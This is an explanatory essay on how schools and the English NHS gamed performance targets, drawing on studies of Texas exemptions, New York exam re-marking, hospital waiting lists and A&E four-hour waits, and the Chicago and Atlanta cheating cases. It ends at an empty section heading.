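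From 1994, Texas required a minimum pass rate from each school as a whole and from its white, black, Hispanic and poor pupils separately, so that no school could neglect one group and rely on the others. Head teachers could also work out from the rule whose exemptions would help the rating most. *Tinkering Toward Accolades* (Cullen and Reback, 2006) found that exemption rates were up to 14% higher for black pupils, and up to 7% higher for Hispanic pupils, in years when the group was doing worse than its schoolmates. These are relative increases, so a 14% increase would turn an exemption rate of 20% into one of about 23%.

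Cullen and Reback call this a moderate degree of strategic behaviour, and it is unlikely to explain much of the "Texas miracle". The share of pupils exempted through special education rose every year, but the overall exemption rate fell after 1995 while pass rates kept rising. The fall came mainly from fewer exemptions for pupils new to a district, partly because the state changed how it identified them. Until 1997, a child listed as Juan Garcia in the autumn records and John Garcia on the spring test was counted as new to the district. Cullen and Reback also cite Hanushek and Raymond's comparison of states, which found no link between strong accountability rules and the number of pupils in special education after allowing for existing trends.

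Schools can also suspend weak pupils so that they miss the test. In *Testing, Crime and Punishment*, Figlio (2006) compared the punishments in more than 41,000 incidents in Florida in which a school suspended two pupils. Schools gave weaker pupils longer suspensions all year round, but the gap widened around the test dates, and only in the grades that took the test. General differences in behaviour between weak and strong pupils could not easily explain this, because both pupils had taken part in the same incident. According to Figlio and Getzler, an early draft emphasised that weak pupils received fewer and shorter suspensions during the weeks of cramming before the test. A school that wanted the best average would do both, keeping weak pupils in lessons while their scores could still improve and then suspending them during the test.

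A high school can also hold weak pupils back in the grade before the test. Vasquez Heilig and Darling-Hammond (2008), in *Accountability Texas-style*, found that as tenth-grade test scores in Texas rose, more ninth-graders repeated the year or disappeared from school. The evidence that the ratings caused this is weaker than the evidence that they caused exemptions, because an earlier study cited by Cullen and Reback found that the trend towards holding back minority pupils in Texas began before the ratings.

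### The Texas pupils as adults

None of these studies shows whether the pupils were worse off in the end. A school under pressure may exempt some weak pupils and teach the rest better, and test scores cannot show which effect was larger because they are the measure in dispute. In *School Accountability, Postsecondary Attainment, and Earnings*, Deming, Cohodes and colleagues (2016) instead used records that link every pupil in the Texas public schools to later college attendance and wages in the state.

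Texas rated its high schools on the share of tenth-graders who passed exit exams in reading, writing and mathematics. To avoid the lowest rating, "Low Performing", a school needed 25% of its pupils to pass each subject in 1995, and this threshold rose by 5 points a year to 50% in 2000. A higher rating, "Recognized", required 80% by 1998. Because the thresholds changed every year, one year group in a school could be safe while the next was at risk of a worse rating or within reach of a better one. Deming and colleagues estimated this risk for the five year groups that entered high school between 1995 and 1999, and compared groups within the same school.

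The researchers also had to keep the schools' gaming from distorting their results. They assigned each pupil to the first high school that pupil entered, even if the pupil later transferred, repeated a year or dropped out. They counted only each pupil's first attempt at the exam. Losing a weak pupil could improve a school's rating but not its result in the study, because the pupil's later education and earnings still counted.

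In year groups at risk of a Low Performing rating, pupils scored higher in mathematics and were more likely to finish high school on time. They took more mathematics, including courses beyond tenth-grade level, which coaching for a basic exam would not have required. More of them attended and graduated from a four-year college, and at 25 they earned about 1% more. Nearly all the benefit went to pupils who had been weak in eighth grade. Deming and colleagues compare the gain in earnings with the gain from having a teacher one standard deviation above average at raising test scores.

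At schools within reach of the Recognized rating, test scores did not improve, and low-scoring pupils took less mathematics, got less education after leaving school and earned significantly less at 25. These schools seem to have classified more low scorers as eligible for special education, which took them out of the rating. Deming and colleagues call the evidence for this explanation strong but suggestive. *When Does Accountability Work?*, their summary for general readers in Education Next, describes exemption as the main response of such schools.

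The two kinds of school may have behaved differently partly because a stronger school can close the same gap with fewer exemptions. Take two schools with 100 pupils each, both 5 percentage points short of the pass rate they need. In the weaker school, 40 pupils pass and the required rate is 45%. It can teach five more pupils to pass or exempt 12 who fail. In the stronger school, 75 pass and the required rate is 80%. It can also teach five more to pass, but it needs to exempt only seven who fail. With only 25 pupils failing, those left to teach may also be the hardest to bring up to the pass mark.

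The study compares schools under more and less pressure within one system, so it cannot show whether Texas pupils as a whole gained from having ratings. It also misses people who left the state, although fewer than 9% of Texas school leavers who went to college left Texas to do so.

In 1999 Texas began to count special education pupils who took the state test. That removed the reward for classifying a child as disabled, but pupils who didn't take the test still did not count. Using Texas records from 1994 to 2019, Guesung Choi found that schools responded by excusing more special education pupils from the test, chiefly those with low past scores. The practice made them less likely to graduate from high school and to have jobs as adults.

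### Heart surgeons and their sickest patients

Surgeons can turn away patients more easily than public schools can turn away pupils. In the early 1990s New York and then Pennsylvania published report cards giving death rates after heart bypass surgery. Both states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, so that surgeons who took difficult cases would not look incompetent. But a surgeon examining a patient may notice a danger that the adjustment leaves out, and can then improve their published rate by turning that patient away.

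Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, tested for this with national records of elderly patients in the federal Medicare programme. They compared heart attack patients in the two states with those in the rest of the country, before and after publication. They included patients who did not have surgery, because choosing healthier patients for surgery improves results among those who have operations but cannot improve results for heart attack patients as a whole. After the report cards came out, bypass surgery shifted towards healthier patients. Patients were also better matched to hospitals, a benefit that publication should bring. On balance, treatment cost more and outcomes were worse, especially for the sickest, and Dranove and colleagues concluded that the report cards did harm, at least in the short run.

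Peterson and colleagues (1998), also using Medicare records, reached a much more favourable view of New York. They found that after the programme began, elderly New Yorkers were more likely to have a bypass after a heart attack, and fewer patients left the state for surgery. Between 1987 and 1992, deaths within 30 days of a bypass fell by 33% in New York, against 19% nationally. The death rates do not settle the dispute, because they would fall whether surgeons improved or merely became choosier. The rise in operations is a better objection because it rules out a general retreat from surgery, although the sickest patients could still have lost out. In a survey of Pennsylvania heart surgeons by Schneider and Epstein (1996), 63% said they had become less willing to operate on the most severely ill. This gives the finding of selection some support from surgeons themselves, but the finding of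 net harm depends more heavily on a comparison of two states with the others over the first few years.

### Taking patients off the English waiting list

Hospitals can shorten a waiting list by treating patients or by removing them without treatment. England's official standard is that 92% of cases on the list for planned hospital care should have waited no more than 18 weeks. The health service has not met it for a decade, and the government set an interim target of 65% for March 2026.

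A case joins the waiting list when a referral starts its clock, and should leave when the hospital reports that the clock has stopped. The clock stops when the patient is treated, refuses treatment or dies, or when a doctor decides to monitor the patient for a while or not to treat them. *Validation* means checking the list for cases that should no longer be there, such as duplicates and patients who have already been treated or no longer want treatment. A list of seven million cases needs these checks, and hospitals carry them out openly, unlike the falsification of waiting lists.

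*Unreported removals* are cases that disappear from the list without a reported clock stop. Nobody counts them directly. NHS England's *Derived unreported removals* (2026), an explanatory note by the body that runs the health service, defines them as a remainder:

unreported removals = list at start of month + new cases − reported clock stops − list at end of month

Validation produces only some of the unreported removals, and some validated cases are reported normally. If a hospital discovers in May that it treated a patient in March, the case becomes an unreported removal, because the May return covers only clocks that stopped in May. But if the check leads a doctor to decide in May that the patient needs no treatment, the hospital can report the case as completed.

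In 2025–26 the health service paid hospitals and other providers for validation, at £33 for each clock stop above an agreed baseline, and the payments came to £32.5 million. The details here come mostly from ministers' answers to MPs, collected in *Repeated parliamentary attempts to obtain information on NHS waiting-list validation and removals* (2026), an unsigned document critical of the government. If all of that money was paid at £33 a case, it covered about 986,000 extra clock stops. The formula pays a hospital for closing a case but not for confirming that a patient still needs to be seen. Before the payments began, HSJ, a trade journal for health managers, reported fears that the scheme could be "wide open to gaming". The health department estimated that the first round, from April to June 2025, led to about 250,000 more removals than in the same weeks of 2024. It holds no figure for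 the total number of cases validation has removed.

### How much of the fall came from treatment

The waiting list reached a record 7.77 million cases in September 2023 and then began to shrink, which ministers put down to record numbers of appointments. Watson and Fisher (2025), in *Why is the planned care waiting list coming down*, an analysis for two health think tanks, questioned this explanation because hospitals were still completing fewer cases than they were taking on, so the list should have grown. Between April 2023 and March 2025, about 245,000 unreported removals a month made up the difference, according to HSJ's account of the analysis.

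For example, the NHS waiting list fell by 87,000 in November 2025, but hospital activity did not rise significantly, according to The King's Fund's *NHS performance stats show tireless work of staff to improve patient outcomes*, a statement by another think tank. Unreported removals rose from about 264,000 to 346,300, according to The Independent's *NHS waiting list falls to lowest level in almost three years*, an increase nearly as large as the fall in the list. The King's Fund accepts that removing someone can be the right decision, such as when a condition has cleared up. It worries about patients who lose their place because they did not answer a letter that never reached them, and notes that 20% of people said they had received an invitation to an appointment after its date had passed.

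NHS England told LBC, in Paul's *NHS 'removing patients from waiting lists'*, that it would be "completely misleading" to say that removals explain the fall. Its own figures support part of that reply. Unreported removals averaged 281,000 a month before the pandemic, or 17% of all removals, and the share has been 14% since 2021. The health minister Karin Smyth said in *NHS: Waiting Lists* (2026) that 21.8 million cases left the list in 2025–26, 3.18 million of them unreported, which is 265,000 a month. Many of these patients had been treated. Where hospitals gave a reason in 2025, 49% of unreported removals were patients starting treatment, close to the 50% among reported completions. At least 73% of unreported removals involved a hospital appointment or admission, compared with at least 87% of reported completions.

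This is good evidence against the views that unreported removals are new or that they are mostly people whom no doctor saw. But hospitals gave a reason for only 113,000 cases, under 4% of the year's total, and those may not be typical. A stable share of removals is also less reassuring than it sounds, because the change in the list is a small difference between very large numbers of additions and removals. The list shrank by 312,463 in the year to March 2026. Unreported removals were ten times that, so a 10% change in their number could produce the whole fall or cancel it.

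The number of completed cases does not measure treatment either. A minister told MPs in June 2026 that more than 85% of removals resulted from patient care, apparently meaning the reported completions. According to NHS England, only about half of those were patients starting treatment. The rest include patients whose doctor decided against treatment after a consultation, which is also care and often good care, but also patients who declined treatment or died waiting for it.

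### The March 2026 target and the months after it

The NHS in England narrowly met its interim waiting-time target in March 2026. NHS England's *NHS referral to treatment (RTT) waiting times data March 2026* (2026) reports that 65.3% of cases were within 18 weeks, up from 62.6% in February. Nuffield Trust's *Welcome news for Streeting as NHS target hit* (2026) calculates that 70% of the year's progress came in the last two months, helped by £120 million of extra funding. HSJ's *Elective target hit after spike in 'unreported removals'* quotes experts who attributed most of March's improvement to a "record" number of unreported removals. Hospitals took on 1,953,170 new cases that month and reported 1,711,407 completions, so on those figures alone the list should have grown by about 242,000. Instead, it ended the month at 7.1 million, down from 7.25 million in January.

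Removing a few cases can change the percentage a lot. Of every 100 cases on the list in February, about 63 were within 18 weeks and 37 had waited longer. Removing four of those 37 would raise the February figure to 65.2%. Removing four recent referrals instead would lower it, so the effect of the March removals depends on how long those patients had been waiting.

Nuffield Trust's *Waiting list progress stalls after NHS 'sprint'* (2026) reports that the list grew again in April. By September it stood at 7.38 million, about 270,000 more than six months earlier, according to COVER's *NHS wait list sees third consecutive monthly increase* (2026). Yet the share within 18 weeks did not fall back. NHS England's *NHS elective performance at 5-year high amid record demand* reports a September figure of almost 66%, the best for five years. This counts against the view that the March result was due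 only to timing. But referrals were also at a record high, and a new referral counts as a short wait. If five new patients join a list of 100 on which 65 are within 18 weeks, the share rises to 66.7% although nobody has been treated.

The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Review of compliance with the Code of Practice for Statistics* (March 2026) concluded that the waiting-time figures still met official standards, but that the public information on unreported removals was too limited to give users confidence. It asked NHS England to explain these removals and set out how it would reduce them. NHS England published an explanatory note in April and added the removals to its monthly tables. Nuffield Trust's *Consistent improvement needed after mixed progress during NHS 'sprint'* (2026) welcomed the new breakdown as a step towards transparency but called the statistics "far from straightforward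 to interpret". NHS England's planning page, *Referral to Treatment (RTT) Waiting Times Statistics*, promised a nine-week effort to improve the data in summer and autumn 2026, with an "analytical deep dive" into why cases leave the list unreported.

Knowing why patients were removed would show how much of the fall came from treatment. To measure the hidden harm, NHS England would also have to find out how many of them still needed care, by following them as Deming and colleagues followed the Texas pupils. In February 2026 an MP asked how the government was preventing wrongful removals. Ministers described the safeguards, which include a doctor's agreement and a letter to the patient, but gave no figure for how many people hospitals had removed by mistake or later put back.

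## Working to the pass mark and the time limit

England's 18-week standard counts a case that has waited 17 weeks as a success and one that has waited 19 weeks as a failure. A wait of 60 weeks is no worse for the figures than a wait of 19. Many targets similarly count how many results meet a threshold, so a change in a result affects the count only if it crosses that threshold.

Suppose 100 pupils take a test with a pass mark of 60, and the marks of ten of them change.

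| Change for ten pupils | Change in the average | Change in the pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| From 58 to 60 | +0.2 | +10 points |
| From 20 to 50 | +3.0 | none |
| From 90 to 62 | −2.8 | none |

The school's pass rate rises by ten percentage points if the pupils just below the pass mark each gain two marks. It doesn't change if the weakest pupils each gain 30 marks or the best pupils each lose 28.

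### Pupils near the pass mark

In *Below the bubble*, Booher-Jennings (2005) studied an urban elementary school in Texas where teachers practised what she calls educational triage. They gave extra help to "bubble kids", the pupils they thought were on the verge of passing the state test, and to pupils whose results would count in the school's rating. They referred others, whom they saw as liabilities to the rating, for special education. Booher-Jennings attributes the teachers' cooperation partly to the district and the wider school system, which equated good teaching with high scores, and to teachers coming to judge themselves and one another in the same way. The study covered only one school, so it cannot show how common the practice was.

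In *Left Behind by Design*, Neal and Schanzenbach (2010) examined test scores across Chicago after the city's own reforms of 1996 and again after the No Child Left Behind Act of 2002. Both times, pupils in the middle of the range made noteworthy gains in reading and mathematics, but the weakest pupils did not. Weak pupils may be harder to teach, which would produce the same pattern even if teachers gave every pupil equal attention. But the required standard differed between grades and years, and the results suggest that teachers shifted their attention to pupils near the current standard.

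Elsewhere weak pupils did gain, both nationally under No Child Left Behind and in the Texas high schools that feared the lowest rating. Part of the difference may be how hard the authorities make the test to pass. A school that wants a better pass rate has reason to help weak pupils if they are close to passing, but less reason if the test is too hard for them.

### Raised marks on the New York Regents exams

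Teachers who mark their own school's exams can raise a pupil's score to the pass mark without teaching the pupil anything. High school pupils in New York State take the Regents exams, which are scored from 0 to 100. In the early 2000s, a pupil needed at least 55 in each of five core subjects for the most basic diploma and 65 in each for the more prestigious Regents diploma. Teachers at the pupil's school marked the papers, including essays and other answers that call for judgement. In mathematics and science, they had to mark every paper that scored between 60 and 64 a second time, but this rule did not cover papers that scored 65 or 66. Rechecking could therefore find pupils who had been wrongly denied a pass, but not those who had passed by mistake.

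Dee, Dobbie and colleagues, in *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation*, analysed 1.6 million core exams that New York City pupils took between 2004 and 2010. The records do not show which marks teachers had changed, so the researchers estimated the number from the distribution of scores. They counted the papers at each score and fitted a smooth curve to the counts, leaving out the scores around 55 and 65. The curve then gave the number of papers to expect at those scores if markers had ignored the pass marks. From this they calculated

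papers moved across the line = ½ × (papers missing just below it + extra papers at or just above it)

The shortfall below 65 and the excess at 65 each estimate how many papers teachers moved, with some error, and averaging them reduces the error. If the curve predicts 500 papers between 60 and 64 and 100 at exactly 65, but the actual counts are 290 and 330, then 210 papers are missing and 230 are extra, which gives an estimate of 220 papers moved.

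By this estimate, teachers had raised about 6% of all core exams over a pass mark, and 44% of those that would otherwise have fallen just short. In mathematics and science, nearly all the extra papers scored exactly 55 or 65, whereas honest correction of mistakes would have put some well above the pass mark. The state's tests for younger pupils, which also had high stakes but which the state marked centrally, showed no jump at the pass mark.

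Pressure on schools does not seem to have been the cause. Teachers raised an even larger share of the near misses in 2001 and 2002, before the federal and city rating systems began. Between 2004 and 2010, schools that were failing federal requirements raised no larger a share than schools that were meeting them (both about 44%). In an experiment that paid staff for better results, schools with the bonus raised a slightly smaller share than those without. Dee and colleagues think that many teachers acted out of kindness, to spare pupils the consequences of a narrow failure, and that the practice had become normal. Some schools raised about a quarter of their near misses and others more than half, and pupils with a record of bad behaviour or frequent absence were less likely to benefit.

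In February 2011 the *Wall Street Journal* exposed the practice. That May the state told schools to stop re-marking papers that had narrowly failed, and in 2012 New York City tried having teachers from other schools mark papers at central sites. The table shows the estimated share of scores just below 65 that teachers raised.

| June exams | Schools in the 2012 trial | Other schools |
|---|---|---|
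| 2010, before the reforms | 73% | 62% |
| 2011, re-marking banned | 17% | 13% |
| 2012, central marking in trial schools only | 0.4% | 12% |
| 2013, central marking everywhere | none detected | none detected |

The ban removed most of the manipulation, and central marking removed the rest. The second drop can be attributed to central marking because manipulation hardly changed in 2012 in schools that still marked their own papers. No school had central marking without the ban, so it is unknown whether central marking alone would have been enough.

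The reforms also allowed Dee and colleagues to estimate how the extra marks had affected pupils. They compared pupils who scored around 65 before and after 2011, and subtracted the change over the same period among pupils who scored higher. They found that a raised mark made a pupil 17 percentage points more likely to finish high school, but 10 points less likely to take the courses and exams required for an advanced diploma.

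What pupils did after failing helps to explain both results. Once teachers stopped raising marks, the share of pupils near the line who passed at the first attempt fell by 27 percentage points. Two years later the share who had passed was down by only 11 points, because many had studied the subject again and retaken the exam, and more of them than before had reached 75. A raised mark could remove an obstacle to a diploma for a pupil close to dropping out, but it also meant that a stronger pupil who needed another term of algebra missed it and was less prepared for the next course. The study does not follow these pupils into college or work, and it cannot show whether employers came to trust the diploma less.

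### Ambulances and the eight-minute limit

A target set in 1996 required English ambulance services to reach 75% of Category A (immediately life-threatening) calls within eight minutes. In 1999–2000 some services managed only 40%. The government made the target a key part of their star ratings in 2002–03, and by the end of that year even the worst service had reached nearly 70%.

The Commission for Health Improvement, then the health inspectorate, examined the distribution of recorded times. In an accurate record, the number of calls answered declines unevenly from one minute to the next. Some services had a spike at eight minutes and very few calls just after it, which implies that staff had recorded times between eight and nine minutes as less than eight. According to Bevan and Hood, the inspectorate found evidence of "corrected" times in a third of ambulance trusts, the public bodies that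 run the services.

A service could also improve its figures without changing a recorded time. The rules left it unclear when the clock started and left room for judgement about which calls belonged in Category A. The share of emergency calls that services put in that category ranged from under 10% to over 50%. In some cases a patient in urgent need had to wait behind a less serious one whose call was graded A. There were also strong allegations that some services had moved ambulance depots from the countryside into towns, where a crew can reach more people in eight minutes. A rural patient who would already have waited 12 minutes could then wait 20 without making the figures worse.

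It is hard to judge how much of the improvement was real. Relabelling responses made in the ninth minute affects only calls that were nearly on time, so it probably doesn't account for all of the rise from 40% to almost 70%. Starting the clock later or regrading calls could have added much more, but no one measured how much.

### The four-hour limit in emergency departments

Emergency departments (A&E in Britain) also had a time limit. The government announced it in 2000 and had it fully in force by the end of 2004. Departments had to admit, discharge or transfer 98% of patients within four hours of arrival, which the government relaxed to 95% in 2010. The share of patients who spent more than four hours in the department fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% by the spring of 2004, even though more people were coming. The National Audit Office, which audits government spending, found that patients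 were more satisfied as a result.

Some hospitals met the four-hour target partly by other means. In surveys by the British Medical Association, doctors reported that hospitals had brought in extra staff and cancelled operations while performance was being measured. Other hospitals made patients wait outside in ambulances until the department was confident it could deal with them within four hours. An ambulance waiting outside cannot answer another call, and Bevan and Hood cite a case in which someone died.

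A separate target required hospitals to find a bed for emergency admissions within 12 hours. Some hospitals put waiting patients' trolleys in hallways and reclassified the trolleys as beds, which met the target without moving the patients to a ward.

In 2004–05, official figures showed that 96% of patients left within four hours, but only 77% of patients in a national survey said they had. Few patients time their visit exactly, and those who answer a survey may not be typical, so the 19-point gap does not measure gaming. But auditors had found weaknesses in how departments recorded time, and two years earlier patients had also reported longer waits than the official figures showed.

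### Why bunching does not prove harm

Emergency waits bunched just inside the four-hour limit, as in the ambulance records, though less sharply. Staff can produce such a spike in three ways, and it looks much the same in each case. They can alter the record. They can take longer over patients they could have dealt with sooner, because using the full four hours carries no penalty. Or they can speed up care for patients who would otherwise have waited longer, which was the purpose of the target.

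The strongest evidence that the target did good comes from Gruber, Hoe and Stoye's *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (2023), which used records of 24.7 million visits to English emergency departments between April 2011 and March 2013, linked to death records. They checked for altered times by looking at the last digit of each recorded wait in minutes. Each digit from 0 to 9 should be about equally common if nobody tampers with the times. The departures from this pattern suggested that staff had miscoded fewer than 1% of records.

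The target applied to every hospital in the country, and there were no systematic data on waits from before it, so the researchers had no patients without a target to use as a comparison group. They constructed one statistically, much as Dee and colleagues did for exam marks. They fitted a smooth curve to the numbers of patients who left before three hours or after about six hours and forty minutes, and used it to estimate how many would have left at each point in between without the four-hour limit. By this estimate, the target shortened affected patients' waits by 21 minutes on average. Patients who left within four hours because of the target, and would otherwise have stayed longer, left 59 minutes sooner.

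Deaths are harder to analyse, because patients who stay longer tend to be sicker. When doctors bring some of them forward, the death rate among those leaving just before four hours will rise even if nobody fares any worse. Gruber and colleagues allowed for this by working out the rate to expect from the new mixture of patients:

expected rate = ρ × (rate for those who would have left by then anyway) + (1 − ρ) × (rate for those brought forward)

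Here ρ is the share who would have left by four hours without the target. The two death rates come from a second smooth curve, fitted to deaths at each length of wait. In an invented example, three quarters of the patients would have left by then anyway, and 2% of such patients die. The other quarter have an expected death rate of 4%. The expected rate for the mixture is then 0.75 × 2% + 0.25 × 4% = 2.5%. If 2.15% die, the rate is 14% lower than expected, and that reduction is taken as the target's effect.

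In the real data, the reduction in deaths within 30 days was also 14%. Within a year the reduction was 3%, mostly because many more patients in the whole group had died by then.

The calculation is valid only if doctors did not pick healthier patients to bring forward. If they had picked younger patients, for example, the average age of those leaving just before four hours would have been lower than the formula predicts, but it was not. Other recorded characteristics gave similar results. Doctors can see things the records leave out, such as visible signs of recovery, so the test makes such selection less likely but does not rule it out.

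The target also distorted medical decisions. Doctors ordered more tests and admitted more patients, and the extra admissions involved so little treatment that Gruber and colleagues regard them as placeholders to stop the clock. These admissions raised the government's payments to hospitals for inpatients by about 5%. Deaths fell most among the groups of patients whose waits had shortened most, but fell no further in groups where admissions had risen most, which suggests that shorter waits saved lives rather than admission itself. In their summary on VoxEU, the researchers acknowledge that this comparison does not prove cause and effect.

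Doctors were gaming the target with needless admissions, but in the same department the target was also helping patients survive. Anyone who looked only at the spike or only at the admissions would have concluded that the target was doing harm.

The study is narrower than its headline result suggests. It estimates what would happen if the limit stopped mattering while staffing and computer systems stayed the same, so it does not measure the whole effect of introducing the policy. Its data come from the years after the government relaxed the target to 95%. Its records time patients only from when they enter the department, so the study leaves out time spent waiting in an ambulance outside and any harm to people for whom no ambulance was free.

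### The four-hour target and corridor care in 2026

Later research also links long waits to deaths. A study of more than 5 million patients in England between 2016 and 2018 found one extra death for every 82 patients whose admission was delayed until six to eight hours after arrival (HealthExec, *Patients waiting 5-plus hours in the ED before hospital admission*). This is an association, and hospitals with long delays may have other problems. Black (2022), in *Long delays to admission in emergency departments cause higher mortality*, used the evidence to argue against NHS England's plan to abolish the target, which critics had called arbitrary and unrelated to patients' health.

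The target is still in use, but hospitals are far below the original 98%. The government set an interim goal of 78% within four hours by March 2026. Hospitals reached 77.1% that month, the best figure since July 2021, as NHS England's *March was busiest month ever for A&Es amid meningitis outbreak* (2026) reports. By September the figure had fallen to 74.4%, according to LBC's *NHS waiting list hits 7.37million despite record treatment levels* (2026).

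The percentage of patients dealt with within four hours is a poor measure of the longest waits, because waits of five hours and 25 hours count equally as failures. Between December 2025 and January 2026, it fell only from 73.8% to 72.5%. Over the same period, the number of people who waited more than 12 hours for a bed rose by 41% to 71,517, the most since records began in 2010, according to The Independent's *What the latest NHS hospital figures for England show* (2026). Even that count leaves out part of the wait, because timing starts when a doctor decides to admit the patient rather than when the patient arrives.

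Many of these patients wait in corridors. Journalists often use the 12-hour figure as a proxy for "corridor care", but the health service published no count of patients cared for in corridors and similar spaces until June 2026. The first figures, in NHS England's *A&Es ‘bore the brunt’ as heatwave piled pressure on NHS* (2026), show an average of 2,241 patients a day in emergency departments in May and another 669 elsewhere in hospitals. Twenty trusts accounted for more than half of the emergency department cases. NHS England labels the data experimental and expects the numbers to change as hospitals get better at collecting them.

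The 669 patients elsewhere were in a similar position to those put in hallway "beds" in the early 2000s. Moving a patient out of the emergency department can stop the four-hour clock even if no proper bed is free, though the figures do not show how often patients were moved for that reason. According to the same announcement, hospitals dealt with 1.86 million people within four hours, the most for any May in a decade. That was about 76% of the almost 2.46 million who came, still below the goal that hospitals had missed in March.

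Much of the delay starts outside the emergency department. In September 2026 patients occupied 94.9% of adult acute beds, and on an average day 13,647 of the adults in hospital were well enough to leave, according to NHS England's *Ominous signs of winter pressure growing* (2026). Even if emergency staff decide within an hour to admit a patient, the patient may wait in a corridor for hours until a ward bed is free.

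## Altered answer sheets and secret waiting lists

A New York teacher who raised an essay's score from 64 to 65 could believe that it deserved the extra mark. A teacher who replaces a wrong answer on a student's multiple-choice test with the right one has no such excuse, and neither does a clerk who enters a false date to hide a patient's wait. Both are falsifying records, whereas English hospitals can lawfully take patients off a waiting list. Teachers and clerks can do this because school staff have to collect the answer sheets and clinic staff have to book the appointments.

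### Vanishing gains in Chicago

Chicago's schools received the Iowa test a week or two before students took it. After the test, staff erased stray marks and darkened faint ones before sending the answer sheets to the district's central office, so a teacher erasing marks would not have looked out of place.

In *Rotten Apples* (2003), the economists Brian Jacob, who had studied the city's score gains, and Steven Levitt tried to estimate how many teachers and administrators abused this access. They used the answers that pupils in third to seventh grade gave to every question between 1993 and 2000, and looked for classes with both odd score changes and odd answers. They could not look for erasures because they did not have the answer sheets.

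Pupils keep much of what they have really learned, but a gain that a teacher has pencilled in disappears the next year unless the next teacher cheats too. Jacob and Levitt ranked each class's average gain from 0 (the smallest in its grade, subject and year) to 1 (the largest), did the same for those pupils' gain a year later, and calculated

score fluctuation = (rank of this year's gain)² + (1 − rank of next year's gain)²

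A class ranked 0.95 one year and 0.10 the next gets 1.71 out of a possible 2. A class with an excellent teacher might rank 0.95 and then 0.50, which gives 1.15.

To judge the answers, Jacob and Levitt predicted how likely each pupil was to choose A, B, C or D on each question, based on the pupil's background and other test scores. They then searched each class for the block of identical answers to consecutive questions that was least likely to have arisen by chance. If 15 weak pupils all get the last five and hardest questions right, someone has probably helped them. They also checked whether answers across the class were unusually alike, whether they were alike on only some questions, and whether pupils missed easy questions while getting hard ones right.

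An honest class can have suspicious answers or extreme score fluctuations, but in most of the data the two were only weakly related. Among the classes with the most suspicious answers, the share with extreme fluctuations jumped. Jacob and Levitt used the weak relationship among ordinary classes to predict how many of these suspicious classes would have extreme fluctuations without cheating, and counted the excess as cheating. For example, if the prediction were 60 classes and the actual number were 160, the estimate would be 100 cheating classes, although nobody could say for certain which 100.

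Using this method, Jacob and Levitt estimated that cheating occurred in about 4 to 5% of classes each year. The true figure is probably higher. When they tested the method by altering real answers, correcting six for each of half the students in a class, it caught fewer than 60% of the altered classes. When they simulated a good teacher who had raised scores by the same amount, it wrongly flagged only 2% of classes.

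Cheating rose after the city introduced its probation and repeat-a-year rules in 1996, but only in low-achieving classes. By the strictest definition, the average rate of cheating on any one test was 1.1%. In a class one standard deviation below average, each of the two rules raised the cheating rate by roughly half a percentage point. Teachers also cheated less when it was harder to do. Cheating was 65% less likely in classes that mixed two grades and so took two versions of the test with different answers.

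### The Chicago retest

In 2002 the head of Chicago's schools, Arne Duncan, invited the two economists to choose classes for a second test a few weeks after the official one. They had to choose using only that year's gains and answers, because the following year's scores did not exist yet. District staff ran the second test and guarded the answer sheets closely. *Catching Cheating Teachers* (Jacob and Levitt, 2002) reports the results for 117 classes, 76 of which were suspected of cheating. The table gives the reading results, on a scale where a typical pupil gains about 15 points a year.

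| Classes | Gain on the official test | Change on the retest | Remaining gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large gains, suspicious answers | 28.8 | −16.2 | 12.6 |
| Ordinary gains, suspicious answers | 16.6 | −8.8 | 7.8 |
| Large gains, normal answers | 20.6 | +0.5 | 21.1 |
| Chosen at random (reading and mathematics) | 14.5 | −2.3 | 12.2 |

Scores in classes with normal answers hardly dropped, so lack of effort cannot explain the drops in the suspicious classes, even though pupils knew that the retest did not count. The contrast was weaker in mathematics, where the most suspicious classes lost 10.7 points and classes with large gains but normal answers lost 3.3.

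The classes with ordinary gains had apparently learned about half as much as a typical class, and cheating had hidden the shortfall. Their official scores would not have attracted attention, because Chicago had recently been retesting the classes with the largest gains.

The district opened investigations into 29 classrooms. It fired six teachers and reprimanded three principals, according to The Chicago Maroon. Jacob and Levitt estimated that about 200 classes cheated on this test every year, but they knew of only one earlier case in a decade in which the district had disciplined anyone for it.

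### Erasures in Atlanta

Georgia's state test was also multiple choice, and the scoring company's scanners could detect erasures. In 2010 a state agency published the company's counts of answers changed from wrong to right on the 2009 test. The company flagged a class if its count was more than three standard deviations above the state average, which it calculated would happen by chance about once in 370 times. In Atlanta, 52 of 90 elementary and middle schools had more than a fifth of their classes flagged, compared with 54 of about 1,800 in the rest of Georgia. At Parks Middle School, counting each class once per subject, the company flagged 51 of 57 results, when chance alone would probably have produced none.

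Erasures cannot show who changed the answers. The governor appointed special investigators, who conducted more than 2,100 interviews. Wilson, Bowers and Hyde, in *Georgia investigation into cheating in Atlanta Public Schools* (2011), concluded that staff had cheated in 44 of the 56 schools they examined. They named 178 educators, 38 of them principals, and 82 confessed. At Parks, a teacher cut open the plastic around the test booklets with a razor blade, copied them, and resealed it with a cigarette lighter. The school's testing coordinator would not tolerate cheating, so the principal took him out to lunch while teachers changed answers. At another school, a child received a passing score even though he had sat under his desk and refused to take the test.

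The investigators mainly blamed the district's targets and the fear of missing them for the cheating. Beverly Hall, the superintendent from 1999, told principals she would replace them if they did not meet their targets within three years, and she replaced 90% of them during her tenure. Schools that met 70% of their targets earned bonuses of $50 to $2,000 for each employee, but the investigators thought this money was a much weaker incentive to cheat than the threat of dismissal and public humiliation. One principal made a teacher crawl under a table at a staff meeting because her pupils' scores were low.

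The district based each year's targets on the previous year's results, which created a ratchet effect. A Soviet manager could hold back output to keep the next target low, but an Atlanta teacher who held back risked her job. Suppose half of a school's pupils can really pass, but the staff report 60%. If the next target is 63% and teaching has not improved, the staff must inflate the pass rate by 13 percentage points instead of 10 to meet it.

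In 2010 the state sent monitors to some Atlanta schools, and the share of flagged results at Parks fell from 89.5% to 4%. At Cook Elementary, where the principal had organised cheating in 2009, the share fell from 40.7% to 5% after he left and monitors arrived. At his new school, which had no monitors, it rose from 3.9% to 19.4%. This rise makes it hard to believe some principals' suggestion that flagged results fell because publicity had made pupils afraid to erase.

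Prosecutors later indicted 35 educators, and 21 pleaded guilty, according to *The Atlanta cheating scandal* (Kasarda, 2015). Hall died before the trial ended. In April 2015 a jury convicted 11 other educators of racketeering. Nine of the 11 appealed, and two lost their appeals and reported to prison in October 2018, according to the encyclopedia article *Atlanta Public Schools cheating scandal*.

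### The cost to pupils and honest teachers

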